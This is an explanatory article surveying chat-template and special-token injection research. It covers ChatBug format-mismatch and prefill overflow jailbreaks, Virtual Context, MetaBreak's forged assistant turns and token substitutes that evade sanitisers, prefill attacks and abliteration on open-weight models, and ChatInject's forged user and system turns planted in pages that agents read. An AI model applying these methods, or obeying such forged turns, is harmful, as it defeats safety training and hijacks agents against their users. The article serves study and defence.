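# Chat-template and special-token injection attacks on aligned language models

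## How a chat becomes a single stream of tokens

Chat-template injection is a family of attacks on conversational language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Qwen. People see a chat as separate messages from known speakers, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens, in which a few reserved markers separate the messages and a label shows who wrote each one. An attacker who breaks those markers, or writes convincing copies of them, can get a model to act against its safety training or treat a stranger's text as an instruction from its user. OpenAI pointed out the risk in 2023, when it first described the format behind ChatGPT, and researchers have published working attacks since 2024.

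### Tokens and the tokenizer

A language model works on tokens, the numbered entries of a fixed vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer splits text into pieces that are in the vocabulary and passes their numbers to the model. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,646 entries, according to its documentation. In the documentation's example, the tokenizer splits the word "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". An English token is roughly three or four characters long.

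Nearly all vocabulary entries are ordinary tokens, which stand for pieces of words or punctuation. A few are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved entries with a structural meaning, such as the start of a text or of a user's turn. Each special token has a written form that programmers can type, often a word between angle brackets and vertical bars, but the model receives it as a single number. The security researcher Carlini writes in *Little Bobby endoftext* that almost every model has a token for the end of a document, and that when GPT-4 produced this token mid-answer, it apparently ended the current document and began a new one.

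A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the tokens so far, picks one, appends it, and repeats until it produces an end token or reaches a length limit. A chat model answers questions the same way. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models, says in its guide *Chat templates* that the "critical insight" for understanding chat models is that they continue a sequence of tokens, just as models without chat training do.

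### How a model learns to chat, and to refuse

Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on conversations so that it answers instead. They show it good answers and reward it for answers that human judges prefer. Safety alignment uses the same methods to train the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

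All of these conversations pass through a chat template, the fixed format that turns a list of messages into one token sequence. Every message has a role. The "system" role is for standing instructions from whoever built the application, "user" is for the person asking, and "assistant" is for the model's own turns. Agents, which are models that can use programs to search the web or open a mailbox, also need a "tool" role for what those programs return. Templates differ between models, even those that share a base model. Hugging Face's guide shows two models based on Mistral-7B, one that puts a pair of tags around each user message and another that puts a role marker before every message. The guide says either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

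The model therefore learned to refuse inside a particular format. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2024) points out that the model has to follow this rigid template but the user does not.

### One message in ChatML

OpenAI's format for ChatGPT was Chat Markup Language (ChatML), and Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes the same format for Qwen's models. ChatML has one reserved token that opens a message and another that closes it. The role is an ordinary word directly after the opening token.

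Suppose a user types "How are you" into an empty chat. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, with a plus sign for joining pieces end to end and line breaks left out, the model receives

$$x = b + r_1 + m + e + b + r_2$$

| Piece | What it is | Kind of token | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | start marker | reserved | template |
| r₁ | the word "user" | ordinary | template |
| m | "How are you" | ordinary | user |
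| e | end marker | reserved | template |
| b | start marker | reserved | template |
| r₂ | the word "assistant" | ordinary | template |

The last two pieces open the assistant's message before it has any text, which makes an assistant's answer the most likely continuation. Without them, as Hugging Face explains, the model might continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A developer can also add text after r₂, called a prefill, and the model will continue from there. One legitimate use is to get an answer in JSON, a common data format, by writing the opening bracket and the first field name and leaving the rest to the model.

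A model should be able to tell easily who wrote a passage. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that it need only look back to the most recent reserved marker and read the role word beside it, which a two-layer transformer could do. This works as long as only the template can produce a start marker.

### One token or six

A user can type the characters of a start marker, twelve in ChatML, into a message. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen3's tokenizer handles them. It may recognise the string and emit the same reserved token that appears at every real boundary, or it may treat the string like any other text and split it into six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same twelve characters, so the request and the server's logs look the same either way.

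The model receives different inputs depending on whether the tokenizer encodes marker text as reserved or ordinary tokens. If it emits reserved tokens, a message that contains an end marker, a start marker and a role name becomes two messages. The second is a forged turn whose tokens are indistinguishable from those of a real one. If the tokenizer emits ordinary tokens, the sequence still holds a single message with some odd punctuation in it. Zhan and colleagues suggest that, because the reserved marker appears only at true boundaries during chat training, the model's internal vector for the marker can become a learned signal that a new turn with instructions has begun. Ordinary tokens carry no such signal, so the model has to infer the turn from the text.

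The attacker chooses the characters, but the tokenizer runs on the server, so the operator's software and settings determine which tokens those characters become. When Zhan and colleagues tested version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for running open models, it turned marker strings in user messages and tool results into reserved tokens. Some hosted services reject such strings. A comment in Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme*, a change to the code of an early Qwen model, states that the default "now has injection attack prevention off". Mistral AI documents a different design, in which the program inserts each marker's token number directly and encodes the text of each message separately. The real markers never exist as text, and a marker typed by a user is encoded as ordinary text unless the message encoder recognises it.

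Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, generally lack this separation by default, although Edelman and colleagues present it as what modern templates do. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers and found that every one converts typed markers by default.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, the March 2023 announcement that opened ChatGPT's model to developers, explained that the model took a sequence of messages, which still reached it as tokens in a format called ChatML. The accompanying ChatML document showed a conversation in two forms. The first was a list in which each marker was a separate object labelled as a token, with the message text in plain strings between the markers. The second put the markers and text in a single string. OpenAI called this the "unsafe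 raw string" format and warned that it "inherently allows injections from user input", much as in SQL injection.

Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can type a quotation mark followed by more SQL and make the database run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

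The comparison with SQL injection is exact at the tokenizer. The raw string corresponds to a query with user input pasted in, the typed marker to the quotation mark, and the fix, separate encoding, to the parameterised query. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy making the same comparison and blaming the decision to let tokenizers parse special tokens in input text. Yang and colleagues call this channel the only part of the prompt-injection problem that allows a guarantee.

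In 2023, OpenAI hoped that ChatML could help "mitigate and eventually solve injections", because it shows the model where each piece of text comes from. The comparison with databases fails here, because a database enforces the separation between data and instructions, while a language model only learns to follow it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model has no inherent distinction between the two, "only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully solved.

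Measurements largely bear this out. Yang and colleagues gave five open-weight models the same planted instruction with different text in front of it. With nothing in front, the models followed it 62.5% of the time. This rose to 99.9% with a forged user turn made of genuine reserved tokens, and to 93.0% with misspelled markers that could reach the model only as ordinary tokens, so most of the increase came from text that merely looked like a boundary. In those runs, the system message stated only the task. When it also told the model to treat the user's message as data, a forged turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model, but removing the reserved tokens reduced that to 50.0%. Preventing the tokenizer from turning untrusted text into reserved tokens therefore helps, but leaves much of the problem in place.

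Edelman and colleagues offer an explanation for what remains. In ordinary training data, the real marker, the surrounding format and the writing style all indicate the same speaker. A model can do well by relying on any of these cues, so training does little to make it rely on the marker alone. An attacker makes the cues conflict, which causes role confusion, where the model attributes text to the wrong role.

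### Who attacks, and from where

Two kinds of people might want to forge a turn. One is a user who writes to the model directly, trying to get around the developer's safety policy and obtain a forbidden answer. The other is a third party who plants instructions in something an agent will read. This second attack is called indirect prompt injection, and its victim is often the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who puts a prompt into a website that an AI visits while helping a user. David C's example is a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application.

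The third party has very little to work with. In the set-up of Zhan and colleagues the attacker controls the text of a single tool result, and has no say over the system message, the user's task or the server. How much a user controls depends on the kind of access, and the formula above gives a convenient way to tell the kinds apart:

- A chat box lets the user write m.
- A chat API, the interface through which programs send messages to a model, also lets the caller write the system message and supply earlier turns, but the server still applies the template.
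- An API with prefill adds the space after r₂.
- A raw prompt hands over the whole of x, markers included. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this.

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues found all of these levels of access among commercial services. OpenAI's own API allowed neither prefill nor changes to the template, Anthropic's allowed prefill, and Microsoft's Azure service accepted raw prompts for GPT-3.5, for which Microsoft published instructions on writing the ChatML markers by hand. Anthropic has since restricted prefill and now returns an error when a caller tries it on a model that does not support it. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for agent-building software, lists Claude 4.6 and all later Claude models as not supporting prefill.

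How much an attacker gains by forging a role depends on how strongly the model ranks roles. The early ChatGPT models hardly ranked them. OpenAI admitted in the ChatML document that it had trained on only a few system messages, and that examples from the user influenced the models far more. Developers now train models on an instruction hierarchy, an approach that Edelman and colleagues trace to work by Wallace and others in 2024. Instructions in the system message outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool's output. A model trained this way should ignore a web page that openly orders it to forward someone's email. If the page's text passes for a user message, however, the model is likely to obey it because it follows the hierarchy, so training it to follow the hierarchy more strictly doesn't prevent this attack.

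### Counting successes

Studies report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For jailbreaks, Jiang and colleagues divide the number of harmful responses by the number of queries. They identify harmful responses in two ways, by checking for stock refusal phrases and by having a second model, Llama Guard 2, judge the responses. The two methods can give very different results. ArtPrompt, an earlier jailbreak that draws suspicious words as pictures made of keyboard characters, scored 73.1% against Llama-2 by the first method and 5.8% by the second. Presumably the model often neither refused nor said anything harmful.

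Studies of agents measure success differently. Zhan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent calls the tool that the attacker named, while Yang and colleagues look for a planted string in the output. Edelman and colleagues add a comparison that most studies lack, the rate at which the model performs the same task when the real user asks for it. In one set of office tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the attacker's instructions and 49.8% of the same instructions when they came from the user, so its failure to carry out the rest of the attacker's instructions is little evidence of resistance.

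## ChatBug, Virtual Context and MetaBreak: jailbreaks through the chat format

A user who wants a forbidden answer can tamper with two parts of the chat format, the markers around the request and the space where the model's answer begins. Jiang and colleagues tried both in 2024 and called the underlying weakness ChatBug.

### Breaking the template, or starting the answer

In the format mismatch attack, the user changes or leaves out the markers and role names. With a prime on every piece that may differ from the template, the model receives

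$$x' = b' + r_1' + m + e' + b' + r_2'$$

The request m stays the same. In the simplest version, the model receives only m. This requires a raw prompt, because any interface that applies the template puts the markers back.

In the message overflow attack, the user keeps the template but goes on writing past the point where the assistant's turn opens:

$$x' = b + r_1 + m + e + b + r_2 + s$$

Here *s* is a prefill that begins a compliant answer, so the attack works through any interface that allows prefill. Anthropic used to promote the feature as a "powerful technique" in its guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, and said it could, for instance, keep Claude in character.

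A few words of prefill can matter so much because of how models learn to refuse. Once a refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later words. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training therefore concentrates its changes near the start of the answer. A user who supplies the start skips the part that training changed most. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports this pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models Jiang and colleagues attacked.

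Leaving out the chat markers may also weaken a model's safety behaviour by removing the tokens where its internal signal of a harmful request normally appears. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models from several families and found this signal overwhelmingly at the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

### Eight models, two ways of scoring

Jiang and colleagues sent the 520 harmful instructions of AdvBench, a standard test set, to four open-weight and four commercial models. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate in percent, first as measured by refusal matching and then by Llama Guard 2. The overflow column shows the most elaborate version, in which a model without safety training wrote five openings for each request.

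| Model | Plain request | No markers | ChatML markers | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | 52.3 / 37.9 | 98.8 / 95.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 | 96.2 / 90.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 5.6 / 3.3 | 51.0 / 31.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 100.0 / 94.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 / 6.3 | 86.5 / 76.9 | – | 65.2 / 66.0 |
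| Gemini Pro | 10.2 / 2.1 | – | – | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.2 / 0.0 | – | – | 90.6 / 80.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.4 / 0.0 | – | – | 68.3 / 48.1 |

Llama-3 answered most requests that came without markers. Surprisingly, it refused almost as reliably with another company's ChatML markers as with its own. Its tokenizer splits ChatML's markers into ordinary tokens, so the model was responding to text that only looked like a chat. Mistral refused more often with ChatML than with its own template. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers between templates, which is true of these two models but not of all eight. Vicuna answered about half the requests sent with ChatML. For GPT-3.5, the attack success rate by refusal matching was 86.2% with Vicuna's plain-text template, about the same as with no markers.

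The two scores sometimes differ widely, as for Vicuna without markers. A model without its usual format probably gives more incoherent or off-topic answers, which refusal matching counts as successes. Refusal matching can also give the lower score. When the opening repeated the request, GPT-3.5 scored 30.2% by refusal matching and 58.1% by Llama Guard 2, presumably because an answer can contain both harmful material and an apology. Llama Guard 2 measures harm better, though it also makes mistakes.

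Both attacks can also be combined with older jailbreaks that change the wording of m. GPTFuzzer, which generates jailbreak prompts by mutating existing ones, succeeded 7.3% of the time on Llama-2, as measured with Llama Guard. Removing the markers raised its success rate to 83.3%.

### Does the cure cost helpfulness?

Jiang and colleagues tested three fixes on Vicuna, the most vulnerable of their open models. Self-reminders surround the request with instructions to be responsible. SafeDecoding uses a second, specially tuned model to make unsafe words less probable during generation. For adversarial training, they put 60% of the AdvBench instructions in attacked form and trained Vicuna to answer each with a set refusal. They kept the other 40% for testing. To measure how each fix affected helpfulness, they used MT-Bench, which grades a model's conversation out of ten.

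| Defence | No markers | Overflow, fixed opening | Overflow, opening fitted to request | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 / 40.4 | 98.5 / 89.4 | 90.4 / 88.5 | 6.28 |
| Self-reminder | 23.3 / 16.3 | 78.8 / 63.3 | 70.4 / 86.2 | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 75.4 / 55.0 | 96.2 / 90.0 | 56.3 / 83.7 | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 epochs | 1.3 / 2.6 | 26.3 / 23.1 | 5.1 / 30.8 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 epochs | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 5.8 / 6.4 | 6.02 |

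Training for twenty epochs (passes over the training data) nearly stopped both attacks, but it also lowered Vicuna's helpfulness score from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a drop from roughly the level of Llama-2-70B to below Llama-2-7B. They call the loss significant and describe a critical trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

The evidence for a trade-off is thin. The loss of 0.26 points is about 4% of the score, and the two fixes that left overflow largely working lowered it by about as much. Three more runs in the paper's appendix weaken the claim further. Jiang and colleagues mixed harmless requests into the training data in different proportions, and MT-Bench scores ranged from 5.26 to 6.36. The highest-scoring run beat the undefended model on helpfulness and cut the success rate of fixed-opening overflow from 98.5% to 20.5%, as measured by refusal matching.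 In the lowest-scoring run, the attack still succeeded 73.1% of the time. If safety reduced helpfulness, the safest runs should have scored lowest, but they didn't, so the training recipe seems to have mattered more.

The near-perfect protection is also open to some doubt, because the test used new requests but the same kinds of attack as the training. Vicuna may have learned to recognise just those attacks. *INSEP* (2026), a later defence, uses a stricter test. It trains the model to refuse after 86 different agreeable openings, then attacks it with openings from a separate set.

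### Virtual Context: a prefill from inside the message

An ordinary chat interface doesn't let users edit the raw prompt or prefill the model's answer. In *Virtual Context*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to get the effect of a prefill through the user's message alone. The user types the marker that separates question from answer, followed by the beginning of a compliant answer. If this works, the model treats the text after the marker as the start of its own answer and continues it.

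The attacker has to know which marker the target model uses. Developers of open-weight models publish their markers, but for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2's special tokens without confirming that the newer models used them.

They tried the method on those two models and on Mixtral, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-70B, with 104 AdvBench requests. Its main purpose was to strengthen existing jailbreaks. Adding Virtual Context to GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, raised the average success rate from 10.4% to 65.4%. DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fictional scenes, gained least, rising from 55.8% to 73.9%, and on GPT-3.5 its success rate fell from 89.8% to 67.3%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that very long prompts weaken the model's attention to the forged boundary. Used alone, Virtual Context raised the success rate of plain requests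 from 1.2% to 54.6%.

These rates come from matching answers against a list of refusal phrases. The list includes everyday words such as "never" and "is not", so the rates could be wrong in either direction. GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the answers were give the rates some support. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers averaged 3.82 with Virtual Context alone and 1.27 with plain requests.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, at least for GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues also recorded how often an answer began in the agreeable way that the forged turn called for. With three of the four jailbreaks, GPT-4's answers began that way less than 7% of the time, yet success rose by 56 to 74 percentage points. Something other than a forged boundary was probably responsible for much of that increase. One possible cause is the way the forged turn is presented, since the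 paper's example prompts disguise it and ask the model to decode it first.

### Why hosted services blunt these attacks

*MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang et al., 2025) repeated the earlier attacks on four newer open-weight models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B and Phi-4. It used the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, whose judge counts a success only if the answer fulfills the request. Some requests are mild, such as drafting a lease, and the models fulfilled 28.0% of all requests without any attack. The rate was 34.7% with Virtual Context, 29.0% with overflow and 25.6% with format mismatch.

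The failure of overflow comes from the template. A hosted service wraps whatever the user types, so after a forged turn the model receives

$$x' = b + r_1 + (m + e + b + r_2 + s) + e + b + r_2$$

where the brackets enclose the user's text. The service adds the last three pieces automatically. They close the forged answer and open a second assistant turn directly after it, a sequence that the model may never have seen in training. The model tends to start afresh, and to refuse.

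This is weak evidence about prefill itself, because Zhu and colleagues typed the assistant's marker into the user's message. Jiang and colleagues had written directly after the real marker, where no later text could weaken the effect.

Format mismatch was tested properly through the raw interface of Ollama, a program for running open models. Llama-3.3 fulfilled 32.3% of requests sent with mismatched formats and 31.6% of plain requests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers have trained newer models so thoroughly on their formats that changing the markers no longer disrupts their behavior. Most large commercial platforms have also retired the raw-prompt interface that the attack needs.

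The success of Virtual Context depended heavily on the model. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of 44 answers from each model. Qwen-2.5 refused to follow the instructions in 90.9% of cases. Llama-3.3 usually decoded the forged turn but never continued it as its own answer. Only Phi-4 regularly continued it, in half the cases, and it was the only one of the four models on which Virtual Context worked well, with a success rate of 58.6% against 37.7% for plain requests.

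### What MetaBreak adds

Zhu and colleagues' tool, MetaBreak, also forges an assistant turn. It then includes examples that make consecutive assistant turns look normal, so the markers added by the service no longer make the forged turn look out of place. On the four models it averaged 62.0%, close to the 66.3% of an attack that forces the response's opening words directly on a local copy of the model. Zhu and colleagues treat that attack as the upper limit for this approach.

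Jailbreaks that only reword the request did about as well. GPTFuzzer averaged 61.6%, and PAP, which rewrites requests to be persuasive, averaged 56.8%. Combining either one with MetaBreak brought the figure above 81%. Rewording also tends to shift the answer away from the original request. For example, Llama-3.3 explained how to write a lease under GPTFuzzer but wrote the lease itself under MetaBreak.

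Zhu and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts for each method by hand. For MetaBreak, 16% of the supposed successes were failures and 20% of the supposed failures were successes. MetaBreak had more successes than failures, so the two kinds of error roughly cancel out, and correcting for both gives a success rate of about 60%, practically the same as before. The errors therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the true rate is higher than reported. The same correction reduces PAP's rate to about 34%, since 40% of its supposed successes were failures. These figures are rough because there were only 25 verdicts of each kind, but they favour MetaBreak more than the headline comparison does.

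To find out whether the reserved tokens mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced each one with a random ordinary token and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The average success rate fell from 62.0% to 28.6%, almost exactly the rate for plain requests. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that misspelled markers work nearly as well as genuine ones, because a misspelled marker still looks like a marker, unlike a random token.

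An obvious defence is to sanitise users' messages by deleting reserved tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that this cut the basic attack's success rate to 26.4%, but that attackers can get around it by substituting ordinary tokens. A model stores each token as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and some ordinary tokens have vectors close to those of the reserved ones. Using the closest ones worked about as well as the original attack, while more distant ones were ineffective. Finding these substitutes requires the model's files, so attackers can't use this method on closed models.

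MetaBreak also got many of its requests past moderation models that screen users' messages.

Zhu and colleagues then turned to seven online services, where MetaBreak averaged 59.8% and plain requests 22.3%:

| Service | Model | Plain request | MetaBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poe | Llama-3.1-405B | 13.6% | 94.1% |
| Poe | Qwen-2.5-72B | 21.4% | 50.7% |
| Poe | Gemma-2-27B | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| Poe | Phi-4 | 21.4% | 39.8% |
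| HuggingChat | Llama-3.3-70B | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| OpenAI API | GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 55.5% |
| Anthropic API | Claude Opus 4 | 23.6% | 59.1% |

The last two rows show a different attack from the others. The chat sites Poe and HuggingChat did not remove reserved tokens from what users typed. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their markers private, so Zhu and colleagues supplied the fake answers as earlier assistant messages, and the server wrapped them in genuine markers. No sanitiser could have caught this, because the messages contained no reserved tokens. To detect it, a service would have to check whether its model had written the turns attributed to it.

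Zhu and colleagues discuss adversarial training and pattern detection as remedies but do little to test them. The programme committee that accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that it hardly explores how easily platforms could patch the weakness, or at what cost.

### Prefill attacks on open-weight models

Anthropic could withdraw prefill from its newer models, but developers of open-weight models cannot. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the largest test of prefill attacks on such models, in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They wrote 23 kinds of prefill, with five variants of each for every request, and tried them on 50 models from six providers. The main test set has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success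 only if two separate judge models rated it as seriously useful to the attacker.

When the attacker could use all 115 prefill attempts on each request, nearly every model gave a harmful answer to almost 100% of the requests. The most resistant of the large recent models, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still did so for 75%. This count favors the attacker, since one success in 115 attempts is enough. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests even in the control condition, which allowed the same number of attempts without prefill. When only the most effective kind of prefill for each model was counted, the rate was between 74% and just over 90% for most of the large recent models, and again lower for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

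The crude prefills of 2024 nonetheless work much less well on recent models. A general phrase of agreement, close to the fixed opening that had a 92.1% success rate on Llama-3-8B by refusal matching, averaged only 19.6% across six recent models. Agreement that named the topic reached 47.1%, and the most effective of the more elaborate prefills reached 73.7%. These figures are only roughly comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, because the requests and scoring differ. Still, developers appear to have dealt with the simplest case.

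Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the answer, give attackers a second place to put a prefill. Several of them produced detailed harmful material in the reasoning and then refused in the answer. Struppek and colleagues reasonably count these as successful attacks, since the attacker can read both. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was much more resistant. Prefills in its reasoning got harmful answers to only 25% of requests, because the model usually went on to note that the request was forbidden. When the attacker skipped the reasoning stage, at least 99% of requests got harmful answers. Skipping it also lowered the model's score on one mathematics benchmark by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill, but a single prefill tailored to the model got harmful answers to 92.2% of requests and lowered the score by less than five points.

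Most of the requests call for general information, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the study is stronger evidence that refusals fail than of how dangerous the answers are. Someone who has the model's files can also use abliteration, which edits the weights to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues found that it had success rates of 78.2% to 98.3% on three models, about the same as all the prefills combined. A defence against prefill alone would not prevent abliteration.

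Researchers have continued to develop both attacks and defenses. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) applied the attack to the official APIs of Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek API lets callers write into the model's reasoning. *J-Anchor* (November 2026) proposes a way to restore refusals after a prefill. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) recommends a classifier that reads only the request, so a prefill in the answer cannot affect it. That would help a company that hosts an open-weight model, but a person running one at home can leave the classifier out.

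## ChatInject: forged turns in the text an agent reads

Users carried out the jailbreaks described so far, but in indirect prompt injection a third party plants the forged turn in a web page, email or file that an agent reads. In *ChatInject*, an ICLR 2026 paper, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much an attacker gains by making part of such a text look like a new message.

### A page that seems to contain a message from the user

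Suppose a user asks an agent for a museum's opening hours. The agent fetches the museum's page, and the software around the model puts the page's text into a tool message. Someone has added a few lines to the page. They imitate the end of the tool message and the start of a user message, which asks the agent to put the museum's summer concert in the calendar. In the notation used earlier, with r₃ for the word "tool", w for the page's genuine text and m′ for the request about the concert, the sequence ends with

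$$b + r_3 + (w + e + b + r_1 + m') + e + b + r_2$$

The brackets enclose everything that came from the page. The user never mentioned a concert, but the model's input now contains what looks like a second request from them.

An attacker's request would probably fail against a model trained on the instruction hierarchy if it appeared on the page as an ordinary sentence. It gains the user's rank when it is disguised as a user message. Chang and colleagues also introduce the request with a forged system message, which ranks even higher. The earlier ChatBug attack disrupted the template to weaken a model's refusals, whereas ChatInject works only if the template has its normal effect.

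Forged markers also let an attacker fake a whole conversation. A user attempting a jailbreak can steer the model gradually over several messages. A web page cannot reply to the agent that reads it, but it can contain both sides of an invented exchange. On the museum page, the invented user might describe a family outing and the invented assistant might offer to help plan it, so that the request about the concert would seem routine.

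### How InjecAgent and AgentDojo score an attack

Chang and colleagues used two existing benchmarks. The simpler one, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 test cases. Each user request needs a tool that returns text outsiders can edit, such as product reviews or shared notes. Thirty of the attacker instructions harm the user directly, for example by unlocking the front door, and the other 32 steal data.

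InjecAgent assumes that the agent has already called the right tool. It supplies a prepared tool result containing the attacker's instruction and records what the agent does next. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool and, when the goal is to steal data, also sends the data to the attacker. In the original tests, one GPT-4 agent obeyed 24% of the instructions, and 47% when each came with a fixed line telling it to ignore everything earlier.

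In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built working mock-ups of an office workspace, the workplace chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent must choose its own tools to finish a task that may take up to 18 calls, and it reads a planted instruction along the way. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairings at over 900.

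Afterwards, fixed checks test whether the money moved or the email went out in the mock-up, so there is no judge model for the attack to fool. The checks also measure utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. One likely reason is that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it.

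### Forged markers against plain text

Chang and colleagues compared a single instruction with an invented dialogue, writing each in both plain text and the target model's own template. The single instruction included InjecAgent's stock line. GPT-4.1 wrote a seven-turn dialogue around each instruction, and the researchers checked the dialogues by hand.

ChatInject tested six open-weight models on all of InjecAgent and on 389 AgentDojo cases, which exclude the office workspace. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, first for plain text and then for forged markers.

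| Model | InjecAgent, instruction | InjecAgent, dialogue | AgentDojo, instruction | AgentDojo, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 / 39.4 | 10.7 / 65.9 | 17.5 / 54.8 | 60.9 / 80.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 / 14.2 | 0.1 / 16.9 | 0.3 / 51.4 | 3.6 / 55.5 |
| Llama-4 | 50.1 / 79.4 | 16.6 / 88.3 | 1.0 / 17.2 | 1.8 / 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 / 57.3 | 0.1 / 71.5 | 0.3 / 20.3 | 17.5 / 48.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 / 67.4 | 17.2 / 61.0 | 5.9 / 29.3 | 12.3 / 13.9 |
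| Grok-2 | 16.5 / 17.7 | 1.6 / 10.4 | 6.1 / 19.3 | 23.7 / 24.7 |
| Average | 15.13 / 45.90 | 7.72 / 52.33 | 5.18 / 32.05 | 19.97 / 38.97 |

Putting the same instruction in forged markers raised the average success rate from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. The forged dialogue had the highest average on InjecAgent, at 52.33%, but the plain-text dialogue succeeded only half as often there as the plain-text instruction. On AgentDojo, the plain-text dialogue succeeded nearly four times as often as the plain-text instruction, so part of the dialogue's effect came from persuasion rather than the format. Combining the dialogue with forged markers didn't always help, as Kimi-K2 followed the forged dialogue less often than the forged instruction on both benchmarks.

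The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed none of the plain instructions but 57.3% of those with forged markers. Grok-2's rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%, which could be chance. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the templates. GLM-4.5 and Qwen-3 have clear markers for each role, while Grok-2 has only a light separator between messages, which they say gives a forged boundary little authority.

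This explanation fits the AgentDojo results less well. Forged markers tripled Grok-2's rate there, a gain of 13 points, which was close to Llama-4's 16. GPT-OSS also has explicit role markers, but its rate with forged markers was 14.2% on one benchmark and 51.4% on the other. The models differ in both training and template, and six models are too few to separate the effects of the two.

When the injected text also imitated the format of the model's tool calls, attacks succeeded even more often for all five models tested this way on InjecAgent, and for four of the five on AgentDojo.

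The attack often disrupted the user's own task too. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of users' AgentDojo tasks without an attack, 50.9% with a plain injected instruction and 28.3% when the instruction had forged markers. A user might therefore notice that something had gone wrong, though perhaps only after the agent had followed the injected instruction. GPT-OSS obeyed almost no plain instructions, but its completion rate still fell from 66.7% to 19.6% because it made needless tool calls and stopped early.

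### Borrowed templates and closed models

An attacker may not know which model runs an agent, so Chang and colleagues also tested each model with other models' templates. On InjecAgent, attacks using another model's template succeeded more often than plain text in only 12 of 35 pairings. Llama-4 followed 50.1% of plain-text instructions but between 14.0% and 40.5% of those in another model's template. On AgentDojo, other models' templates succeeded more often than plain text in 25 of 34 pairings, though often by only a percentage point or two.

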